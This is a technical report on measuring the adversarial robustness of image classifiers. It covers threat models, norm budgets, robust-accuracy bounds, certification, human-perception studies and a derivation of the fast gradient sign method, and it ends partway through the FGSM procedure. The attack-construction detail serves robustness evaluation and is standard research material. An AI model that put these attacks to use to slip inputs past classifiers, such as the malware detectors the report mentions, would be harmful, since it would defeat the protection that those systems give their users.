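# Measuring the adversarial robustness of neural networks with FGSM, PGD and JSMA

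## What an attack measures about a trained model

An adversarial attack on a neural network searches for a small change to an input that makes the trained network give a wrong answer. Somebody may use such an attack to get a malicious file past a malware detector, but researchers can also use one to measure a network's robustness. Test accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the network gets right, and a network can score very well on it even if a barely visible change to almost any of those inputs would change the answer. Researchers detect this weakness with attacks such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). All three use the network's derivatives to decide how to change the input.

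### Scores, loss and two kinds of gradient

The networks in this report are classifiers, which assign an input, such as an image stored as a list of pixel values, to one of a fixed number of classes. A classifier computes one real number per class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest logit. The result depends on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 66%, 24% and 10%. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the true class, so if the first class is the true one, the loss is 0.42. If a slight change to the image moves the logits to 1.2, 1.6 and 0.1, the true class gets 35% and the second class gets 53%. The loss rises to 1.04 and the model's answer is wrong.

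The loss on an input does not always determine whether the model's answer is right. A loss below ln 2, about 0.69, guarantees a right answer, because the true class then has more than half the probability. Above that, a model with three or more classes may be right or wrong. Attacks still use the loss because it changes gradually as the pixels change. The error stays constant until the answer switches between right and wrong, so it gives a search no direction.

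The search follows the gradient, the list of derivatives that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training takes derivatives with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss while the data stays fixed. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses derivatives with respect to the input to change the pixels so that the loss rises. Backpropagation computes both sets of derivatives. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes the early attacks as taking the gradients that normally update a network's parameters and using them to update the input instead.

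### The 2013 discovery

In 2004, two groups showed that linear spam filters had adversarial examples, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed the same for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image and a wrong class, then used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation routine that works from gradients, to search for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that made the network output that class. In one example, the network classified a slightly altered picture of a vehicle as an ostrich.

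On some datasets, including the large photograph collection ImageNet, a person could not tell the altered images from the originals. The same altered image often fooled networks with a different architecture, or networks trained on a different part of the data. Szegedy and colleagues named these inputs "adversarial examples". In the same year, Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a gradient-based attack on classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs.

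In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that generating adversarial examples with L-BFGS was too slow to make training on them practical, and proposed FGSM as a faster replacement.

### Stating the terms of the test

A measurement needs a precise limit on how much an input may change. From here on, an adversarial example is an input changed within that limit so that the model misclassifies it. The limit is part of a threat model, the set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that every evaluation needs a threat model, even an evaluation with no security purpose, because otherwise no experiment could refute a claim that a model is robust. A complete threat model could specify, for example, that the attacker has the weights, may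 change each pixel by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class.

The main distinction between attackers' aims is between untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong class, and targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model outputs a class chosen in advance. A targeted success is also an untargeted one if the chosen class is wrong, but not the reverse. If a targeted attack fails to make the model classify a 3 as an 8, it may still be easy to make the model classify it as a 5, so a test of general robustness has to try the other classes too.

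A white-box attack uses the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attack works with little more than the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. Some definitions of white-box access, including that of Vassilev and colleagues, also cover the training data, but FGSM, PGD and JSMA do not need it. Real attackers seldom have the weights, but evaluators assume they do in order to test the worst case. A model that withstands every white-box attack within the limit also withstands every black-box attack within it, but resistance to black-box attacks does not guarantee resistance to white-box ones.

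That leaves what the attacker may change. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε, on the size of the change in a chosen norm, meaning a rule for measuring size. Three norms matter here:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input feature.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L0 norm is the number of features that change at all, however much each one changes. It is a count and, strictly speaking, does not qualify as a norm.

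Different norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all) with values from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by 0.9 gives an L0 size of 1 and an L2 and L-infinity size of 0.9. Changing every pixel by 0.05 gives an L0 size of 784, an L2 size of 1.4 and an L-infinity size of 0.05. The first change is smaller under L0 and L2, but the second is smaller under L-infinity, so a result that gives ε without the norm cannot be interpreted. The evaluator chooses both the norm and ε, normally so that no change within the budget would alter the true class.

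### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and goes on classifying correctly under every change within the budget. For N test inputs $x_i$ with true classes $y_i$, and a model $f$ that outputs a class,

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

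The bracket is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula takes the minimum over all allowed changes δ, so an input scores 0 if even one of them makes the model answer wrongly. For images, δ must also leave every pixel within its valid range. Since δ = 0 is always allowed, an image that the model already gets wrong scores 0, and robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. Papers differ on whether to call such an image an adversarial example, but it counts as a failure in this formula.

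Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the same idea with the loss in place of the count:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the weights, S for the set of allowed changes and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the allowed change with the highest loss. The outer minimum is adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated against it as training goes on. When somebody evaluates a finished model, θ no longer moves and only the inner problem remains.

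The three attacks approximate that kind of search in different ways. FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every feature by ε in the direction that raises the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the input back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. JSMA uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every model output with respect to every input feature, to find the few features that have the most effect in pushing the input towards a chosen class, then changes those.

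JSMA, like the 2013 attack, instead tries to find the smallest change that produces the wrong class. The result is easy to convert to fixed budgets. If the attack finds a change of size 1.2 that works, the input counts as broken at every budget of 1.2 or more in that norm.

### Why the measurement is one-sided

Computing robust accuracy exactly is usually infeasible. Even if the attacker could only raise or lower each pixel by exactly ε, the 784-pixel image would have 2^784 candidates, a number with 237 digits. Random sampling doesn't solve this, because it can easily miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. An attacker who follows the gradient may find one directly.

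Evaluators run an attack and count how often it succeeds. Each success produces an altered input, and anyone with the model can confirm that the change is within the budget and that the output is wrong. If the attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist, because the attack tried only some of the allowed changes. It may have taken too few steps, started from an unlucky point, or been unable to use the model's gradients, a condition called gradient masking.

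Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound. A failed attack is some evidence of robustness, but how much depends on the effort and skill behind it. Past defences give little reason to trust such evidence. By 2019, according to Carlini and colleagues, other researchers had quickly shown most published defences to be ineffective.

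### Counting over several attacks

A single successful attack shows that a model is vulnerable on that input, so results from different attacks should be combined input by input, counting an input as broken if any attack succeeds on it. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. Attack A breaks 300 of those and attack B breaks 350. Both attacks break 250 of the same images, so together they break 400 different images.

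| Attack | Images broken | Still correct | Upper bound on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 900 | 90% |
| A | 300 | 600 | 60% |
| B | 350 | 550 | 55% |
| A or B, image by image | 400 | 500 | 50% |

The joint bound is 50%, lower than the 55% from B, the stronger attack, because A broke 50 images that B missed and those images are just as vulnerable as the rest. This bound can't be calculated from the 60% and 55% alone. With those totals, it could be anywhere from 25%, if the attacks broke no images in common, to 55%, if B broke every image that A broke. An evaluator therefore has to keep the results for each image as well as the totals.

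Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, used the name attack bundling for counting an input as broken if any of several attacks succeeds on it, and showed how misleading it can be to report accuracy against each attack separately. If each of 100 attacks breaks a different one of 100 inputs, the model is 99% accurate against every attack alone, but its robust accuracy is zero. Repeated runs of one attack from different random starting points count as separate attacks under the same rule.

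Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several attacks on an input and keep whichever works. This is a modest assumption in the white-box setting, where the attacker has a copy of the model and can try them all in private.

### Bounds from below

Certification shows that an input is safe with an argument that covers all the allowed changes at once. One method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values that each input feature may take and computes, layer by layer, a range guaranteed to contain each value inside the network. If the lower bound on the true class's logit is above the upper bound on every other class's logit, no allowed change can alter the answer.

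The ranges are wider than they need to be because the method ignores much of how the values move together, so many robust inputs fail to get a certificate. The share that does get one is a lower bound on robust accuracy. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) pairs it with an upper bound, which is one minus the share broken by a strong attack such as PGD. The paper calls the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", a term a reader might expect to mean the result of an attack. In the hypothetical count above, if a certificate covered 200 of the 1,000 images, robust accuracy would lie between 20% and 50%, with 300 images undecided.

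Attacks and certificates can leave a very wide range of possible values for robust accuracy. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) examines text classifiers built on Mamba, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step, when the attacker may replace words with synonyms. Three ordinarily trained models had 85% to 88.5% accuracy on the original documents and 50.5% to 53.5% under attack. The certificates proved robustness for none of the documents. We can conclude only that robust accuracy is between 0% and about 50%, and we cannot tell from these results whether the attacks were too weak or the certificates too loose.

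Certificates have other limitations. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that exact verification often takes too much computation even for networks of modest size. Less demanding methods often require a network designed to be verified, and some certify a modified classifier instead of the original. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a technique that averages the model's predictions over inputs with random noise added, so the guarantee holds only for the averaged classifier. A certificate also covers only the inputs that were checked, so it proves nothing about images outside the test set.

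## Choosing the norm and the size of the perturbation

Most researchers choose the norm and ε from a short list of standard budgets, which makes their results easy to compare. Some of these budgets are based on what an image file can store or what a person can read. Others became common because an influential paper used them.

### One classifier under three norms

With a linear classifier, we can work out by hand what each norm permits. Suppose an input has four features, each between 0 and 1. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs one class if this score is positive and the other if it is negative. With weights w = (1, −2, 0.5, 1.5), input x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) and no bias (a constant added to the score), the score is 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.5. To change the predicted class, an attacker has to lower the score by more than 0.5.

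Under the L-infinity norm, the attacker moves all four features by the full ε. The second feature goes up, because its weight is negative, and the others go down. The score falls by ε × (1 + 2 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 5ε, which brings it to zero at ε = 0.1. The input is then (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2).

Under L2, the attacker does best by moving each feature in proportion to its weight. The second feature rises by 0.133, while the third, whose weight is a quarter the size of the second's, falls by 0.033. The score falls by ε times the Euclidean length of the weight vector, √7.5 ≈ 2.74, so the boundary lies at a distance of 0.5 / 2.74 ≈ 0.18.

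Under L0, changing one feature is enough. Raising the second feature from 0.4 to 0.65 brings the score to zero, and the attacker can raise it further, up to 1. Lowering only the first feature below 0.1 would also work. Changing only the third or only the fourth would not, because lowering them to 0 reduces the score by only 0.25 and 0.45, respectively.

| Change that reaches the boundary | L0 size | L2 size | L-infinity size |
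|---|---|---|---|
| All four features by 0.1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Each feature in proportion to its weight | 4 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Second feature only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each change is the smallest possible in one norm and larger than necessary in the other two. For linear scores, *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general rule that an L-infinity budget of ε can move the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For another norm, the corresponding dual norm of the weights replaces that sum. The L2 norm is its own dual, which is why the Euclidean length of the weights appeared above. A neural network has no single set of weights like this, but very close to a given input, its gradient takes the place of the weights.

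In images, an L-infinity budget permits faint noise over the whole picture, and an L0 budget permits a few pixels to go from black to white. An L2 budget permits either kind of change, within limits. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 features. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows one feature to change by 0.5, or all of them to change by about 0.009 each.

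### Where the customary budgets came from

Goodfellow and colleagues based the size of the perturbation on the precision of the data. An 8-bit image stores each value as one of 256 levels, so it discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. They reasoned that a classifier should not change its answer if every feature changes by less than that. Their ImageNet example attacked GoogLeNet with ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit after GoogLeNet converts the image to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, that bit would be 0.0039, so GoogLeNet's scale was presumably almost twice as wide.

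For MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a maximum change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is about 64 times the smallest difference the image file can store, so the file's limited precision cannot justify it. The paper's reason was that MNIST pixels are nearly binary, each recording "ink" or "no ink". A change of 0.25 leaves a fully inked pixel at 0.75 or more and a blank one at 0.25 or less, and people can still read the digit without difficulty.

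Mądry and colleagues set ε to 0.3 on MNIST and to 8 on CIFAR-10, where they measured pixel values from 0 to 255. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture visual similarity and took the L-infinity norm from earlier work as a natural choice, but they presented the two values of ε only as settings for their experiments. They also pointed out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which would defeat any classifier. They used this limit to question an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM.

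Standard tests then fixed the perturbation budgets. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and ran it on more than 50 published models. It used L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and L2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with the same L-infinity budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and the same L2 budget for CIFAR-10.

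These remain the reference values in 2026. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses them and also uses budgets of 12 on CIFAR-10 and 40 on ImageNet in the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the changes.

According to Croce and colleagues, researchers had chosen these thresholds so that every image within the budget should keep its true class. Measuring how far apart the classes are partly checks this. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) compared images of different classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, a subset of ImageNet, and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Except for a handful of noisy or mislabelled examples, they were more than 2ε apart at the usual budgets. In SVHN, with three bad examples removed, the closest training images from different classes were 0.094 apart, three times the usual ε of 0.031.

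*Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) sets the budget at half the smallest distance between classes, which for SVHN would be 0.047, or 12/255. At this budget, a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust on the whole dataset. But the distance is measured only between collected images, so an image that appears in no dataset can lie within the budget of an image of a 3 and look like a 5.

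### Pixel counts and the human study

L0 has no comparable standard. Scionis and colleagues note that the available benchmarks do not cover it, so researchers set their own limits on how many pixels an attack may change. Papernot and colleagues, who introduced JSMA, let it change up to 113 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels (14.5%). They chose that limit because raising it hardly increased the attack's success rate. Successful attacks changed 32 pixels on average.

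They also tested whether people could still read the altered digits, in three experiments with 349 participants from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants said whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. In the first experiment, 74 people saw unaltered images and named 95.3% of them correctly.

The second experiment varied the number of pixels the attack changed, setting each changed pixel to full intensity. It used 1,707 images and 184 participants. People identified about 90% of the digits correctly when the attack had changed up to 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), and 71% when it had changed more.

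The third experiment, with 203 participants and 5,355 images, varied how much each chosen pixel changed. Participants were about as accurate as on the original images when pixels changed by no more than 0.7 in either direction, but accuracy was again about 90% when they changed by 1.0. An L0 budget does not distinguish these cases because it limits only the number of pixels changed.

The study supports a budget of about 112 pixels for this attack on this dataset, which lowers human accuracy by roughly five percentage points. Papernot and colleagues also made the stronger claim that people cannot perceive the changes, but their questions did not test this, since someone can see scattered white specks around a 4 and still call it a 4.

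### Converting between norms

For an input with *n* features, the L2 length of a change is at least its L-infinity size and at most √*n* times that size. It reaches the maximum when every feature changes by the full amount. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 features, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to about 1.74.

| Dataset | Features | L-infinity budget | Longest L2 change it allows | Usual L2 budget |
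|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 | varies |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3 |

The usual L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 0.5, is thus less than a third of 1.74, the largest L2 length that the L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. But it lets a single feature change by 0.5, about 16 times as much as 8/255, so each budget permits changes that the other forbids. A model that withstood every L2 change up to 1.74 would also withstand every L-infinity change up to 8/255. Robustness at 8/255 in L-infinity, however, guarantees robustness only up to 0.031 in L2, and models can be robust in one norm and weak in another.

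Researchers use different rules to set comparable budgets in two norms. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) bases its L2 budget on the L2 length of the largest perturbation that its L-infinity budget allows. With an L-infinity budget of 3/255 and 150,528 features, that length is about 4.6, which the paper rounds up to 5. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) pairs five L-infinity budgets from 2/255 to 32/255 with L2 budgets from 0.125 to 2, each about 16 times as large as its L-infinity counterpart. With this ratio, the lengths would match only for an input with about 254 features, far fewer than even an MNIST image has. Labelling both budgets in a pair "medium", for example, therefore does not mean that the two attacks are equally constrained.

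L0 budgets are even harder to convert to other norms. Changing *k* features by up to 1 each gives an L2 length of up to √*k*, so changing 112 greyscale pixels can give an L2 length of up to about 10.6. An L0 budget of one pixel lets that pixel change by the full 1, so an L-infinity budget must be at least 1 to cover every change it permits.

The same L-infinity budget allows a larger L2 change on a larger image, because the attacker has more features to change. Croce and colleagues still apply 4/255 to every ImageNet model regardless of resolution, reasoning that an L-infinity budget limits each feature separately. They treat resolution as a design choice, like the network's architecture.

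### A single budget, the smallest change, or a curve

A run with a fixed budget tests one ε, while an attack that looks for the smallest successful change covers them all. If $d_i$ is the smallest successful change that the attack found for image *i*, with $d_i=0$ for an image that the model already gets wrong, then accuracy under attack at budget ε is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d_i>\varepsilon\big].$$

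The curve of ρ against ε starts at ordinary accuracy and falls towards zero. Like any accuracy measured under attack, each value of ρ is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Suppose two models each classify the same ten images correctly. An attack breaks model A on all ten at a distance of 0.04. It breaks model B on three at 0.02 and on the other seven at 0.08.

| ε | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
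|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 8/255 (0.031) | 100% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 70% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

Model A looks far more robust than model B at the usual budget, but far less robust at 0.05. The median distance is 0.04 for A and 0.08 for B, which favours B but does not show that B is weaker on three of the images. Both summaries are correct, but only the curve of accuracy against budget shows both B's advantage at the median and its weakness on those three images.

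Carlini and colleagues recommend drawing this curve and extending it until accuracy reaches 0%. For attacks without a fixed limit, they recommend the mean or median distance as the most useful single number, since the success rate of such an attack should always be 100%. For attacks like PGD, which need a budget in advance, the simple method is to run the attack again at each ε. Carlini and colleagues and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggest a binary search for each image instead. If the attack succeeds at 8/255, for example, the next value to test is 4/255, and if that fails, 6/255.

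A curve of accuracy against perturbation size can show a steep drop just beyond the budget the model was designed for. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST model against perturbations of up to 0.3. Its accuracy held up to that point and fell sharply soon after. A test at 0.3 alone would miss this drop, and a reader might assume that the model was nearly as accurate at 0.35.

Scionis and colleagues measured how much the choice of ε affects model rankings, using 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models. When they changed ε from its reference values, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under L-infinity. However, only one pair of models had L-infinity curves that crossed above the reference ε. Much of the reordering in that norm therefore probably happens at smaller values of ε.

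They propose to rank models by the area under the curve. For each image they take the largest distance that any model in the comparison achieved. They then draw the curve of an imaginary best model with these distances, and divide each real model's area by the imaginary model's area. This gives one ranking without a reference ε. The range of ε still matters somewhat, because the area gives weight to every budget up to the point where the imaginary model fails on every image, and some of those budgets may allow changes large enough to alter what the image shows. Adding a model to the comparison can also change the other models' scores.

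### Errors of scale and counting

The size of a perturbation budget depends on the scale the software uses for pixel values. A budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 becomes 0.0314 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.0627 on a scale from −1 to 1. Applying a budget of 8 to an image on the 0-to-1 scale permits any change, while applying 0.0314 to an image on the 0-to-255 scale permits almost none and makes the model look robust. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, state that they measure everything on the 0-to-1 scale, so turning a greyscale pixel from black to white counts as 1.0 and not 255.

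Normalisation causes a less obvious error. Many networks first subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a budget of 8/255 in pixel units becomes about 0.125 in normalised units. An evaluator who forgets this and applies 8/255 after normalisation has tested a budget of only 2/255 in pixel units. When each colour channel has its own standard deviation, each needs its own converted budget, and the limits of the valid pixel range need normalising too. It is safer to make normalisation the first layer of the model, so that the attack works on unnormalised pixels.

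Older papers may measure ε on a different scale. Goodfellow and colleagues reported a CIFAR-10 error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1, but they had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5. Their ε was therefore about a fifth of a standard deviation, and it can't be compared with the customary 8/255 without undoing that preprocessing. Some papers also round 8/255 to 0.031, which is about 1% smaller, and Croce and Hein list those models separately.

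People often confuse counting pixels with counting colour values when they measure L0. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes, because they see no reason to assume that an attacker can change one colour of a pixel but not the others. Other attacks count each colour value separately. On CIFAR-10, a 10% limit allows changes to 102 pixels under the first rule. Under the second, it allows changes to 307 colour values, which could be in 307 different pixels, three times as many as the first rule permits.

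Measuring the finished images catches most of these mistakes. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) computes the L-infinity size of the perturbations in its stored adversarial images and finds a maximum of exactly 8/255 in every condition, with averages just below. A maximum four times too large or too small would have revealed a scaling error.

### The mismatch with human perception

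The usual budgets are based on the assumption that a change within the limit never alters an image's true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for counterexamples on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and then moved the original towards it within the budget. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results. The researchers counted an altered image as a success when at least 70% of its labels agreed on a digit other than the original.

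| Allowed change | Method | Share of images that became another digit |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | By hand | 88% |
| L0 | Program | 55% |

The successful L0 changes made by Tramèr and colleagues altered a median of 25 pixels, fewer than the 32 that JSMA changed on average. Yet participants in the JSMA study still read about 90% of the digits correctly with up to 112 pixels changed. The results differ because Tramèr and colleagues chose pixels that turn one digit into another for a person, while JSMA chooses pixels for their effect on the network. An L0 limit restricts only the number of changed pixels, so it does not distinguish between these two kinds of change.

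Robust accuracy always compares the model's answer with the original label, so when a perturbation turns a 3 into a 5, a model must keep answering 3 to count as robust. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with a model proven to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST under L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. On the images their program made at 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered images whose true label had changed.

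A smaller ε would reduce the problem but might not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues found that even models trained to be robust at ε below 0.1 did worse than an undefended model on their altered digits. A better distance measure is also hard to find. They proved that a distance that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could classify a new image by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

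MNIST budgets are unusually large, so it matters whether the same thing happens at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a model that reached 73.71% accuracy against AutoAttack, a record at the time. Under attack, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 then classified the altered version of each. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four named the original class, or if one person did so with high confidence.

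By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, most people made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had in effect drawn an object of another class. The rest showed no clear object. People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. Assuming people would classify all the remaining images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%.

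The exact share is uncertain. All three people belonged to the research team, and CIFAR-10 images are so small that some are hard to recognise even before an attack. The model's robustness also contributed. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier evidence that images made to fool a robust network fool people more easily than images made to fool an ordinary one. To fool a robust model, an attack may have to change what the picture shows instead of adding the meaningless noise that can fool a weak one.

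Measures of image similarity also show that ε does not determine how distorted an image looks. Two common ones are LPIPS, a learned distance that is 0 for identical images, and SSIM, which compares local structure and is 1 for identical images. *RAID* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average LPIPS of 0.09 at ε = 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.07 even though every image had the same budget. At ε = 32/255, average LPIPS rose to 0.40 and average SSIM fell from 0.85 to 0.47.

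*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* compares its 8/255 perturbations with ordinary image edits. The perturbations had an average LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the image as a near-lossless JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. They were visible on close inspection in a minority of images, so the paper calls them small but does not claim they are invisible.

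Another approach is to ask people who know the application. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and voted on how much noise would go unnoticed. They set limits of 16/255 in L-infinity, twice the CIFAR-10 value, and 2 in L2, four times the CIFAR-10 value. For one of the L0 attacks, they allowed a count of only 1. These budgets are clearly tied to the threat, but they apply to one kind of image, and another panel might have voted differently.

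### Reasons to keep fixed budgets

Few defenders of norm budgets claim that these budgets match human vision. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that no distance metric measures perceptual similarity perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says the same, but adds that a norm at least gives a mathematically explicit threat model. Anyone can check whether a change is within 8/255, whereas two laboratories that ask their own panels which images look the same will get different limits, and their results will not be comparable. RobustBench could rank models from more than 120 evaluations because all entries on a leaderboard faced the same budget.

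Croce and colleagues also describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient. A model may withstand all of them and still fail on an image that is rotated or has shifted colours. But a model that answers "ship" when faint noise is added to an image that still looks like a horse is not robust under any broader definition. This argument for necessity holds only while the changes preserve the true class, so it is strong at 4/255 or 8/255 and weak for MNIST at 0.4.

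Even at 8/255, invalid images matter more as models improve. The 727 invalid images make up about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set. They hardly affect the assessment of the model of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 45.8% accuracy against their strongest attack in 2017. For a model with 73.71% accuracy under attack, they account for about 7 of the 26 percentage points of error, and the other 19 are mistakes that people would mostly not make.

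Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their model's score to 79.49%. This keeps the fixed budget and removes the cases where that budget fails. But they found those images by attacking one model, and an attack on another model would alter the same photographs differently, so the list may not apply to other models. An evaluator can instead keep the full test set for comparison with earlier work, have people label the altered images that the new model misclassified, and report both scores.

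## Running the fast gradient sign method

FGSM replaces the loss with a linear approximation around the input. The attacker's problem then has a closed-form solution, which requires one gradient computation per image.

### Deriving the attack

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the original input $x$, with one derivative $g_i$ for each feature. For a small change δ,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

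The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no $\delta_i$ exceeds ε in either direction. Under the L-infinity norm each feature has its own limit, so moving one feature leaves the allowance of the others untouched, and the attacker can maximise each term separately. The best choice is $+\varepsilon$ where the derivative is positive and $-\varepsilon$ where it is negative. Either way, the term adds $\varepsilon|g_i|$ to the loss. The altered input is therefore

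$$x'=x+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where sign returns +1, −1 or, for a derivative of exactly zero, 0. The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives.

Suppose the derivatives of the loss with respect to three features are 2, −1 and 0.01, and ε is 0.1. FGSM changes the features by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, for a predicted rise in the loss of 0.301. The third feature contributes only 0.001 of that, but it moves as far as the others because the L-infinity norm measures only the largest change, so moving the third feature by 0.1 doesn't increase the norm.

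The L2 limit applies to all the features together, so the best change is $\varepsilon g/\|g\|_2$, which is proportional to the derivatives, as it was to the weights of the linear classifier. With the same derivatives and ε = 0.1, the three features change by 0.089, −0.045 and 0.0004, and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.224. Both predictions follow from the dual-norm rule for linear scores. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) applies this rule to the loss, with the gradient in place of the weights.

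The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the L2 version Fast Gradient L2. Another variant, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls Fast Gradient Value, adds ε times the raw gradient, so ε no longer limits the change. If the largest derivative is 0.01, an ε of 0.1 moves no pixel by more than 0.001, and almost any model will look robust. It is easy to leave out the sign by mistake, because the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, omits it from its formula for FGSM.

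### Running it on a test set

For each image, the evaluator does the following:

1. Run the model in its test configuration and compute the loss against the true class.
2. Backpropagate to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Add ε to each pixel whose derivative is positive and subtract ε from each pixel whose derivative is negative.
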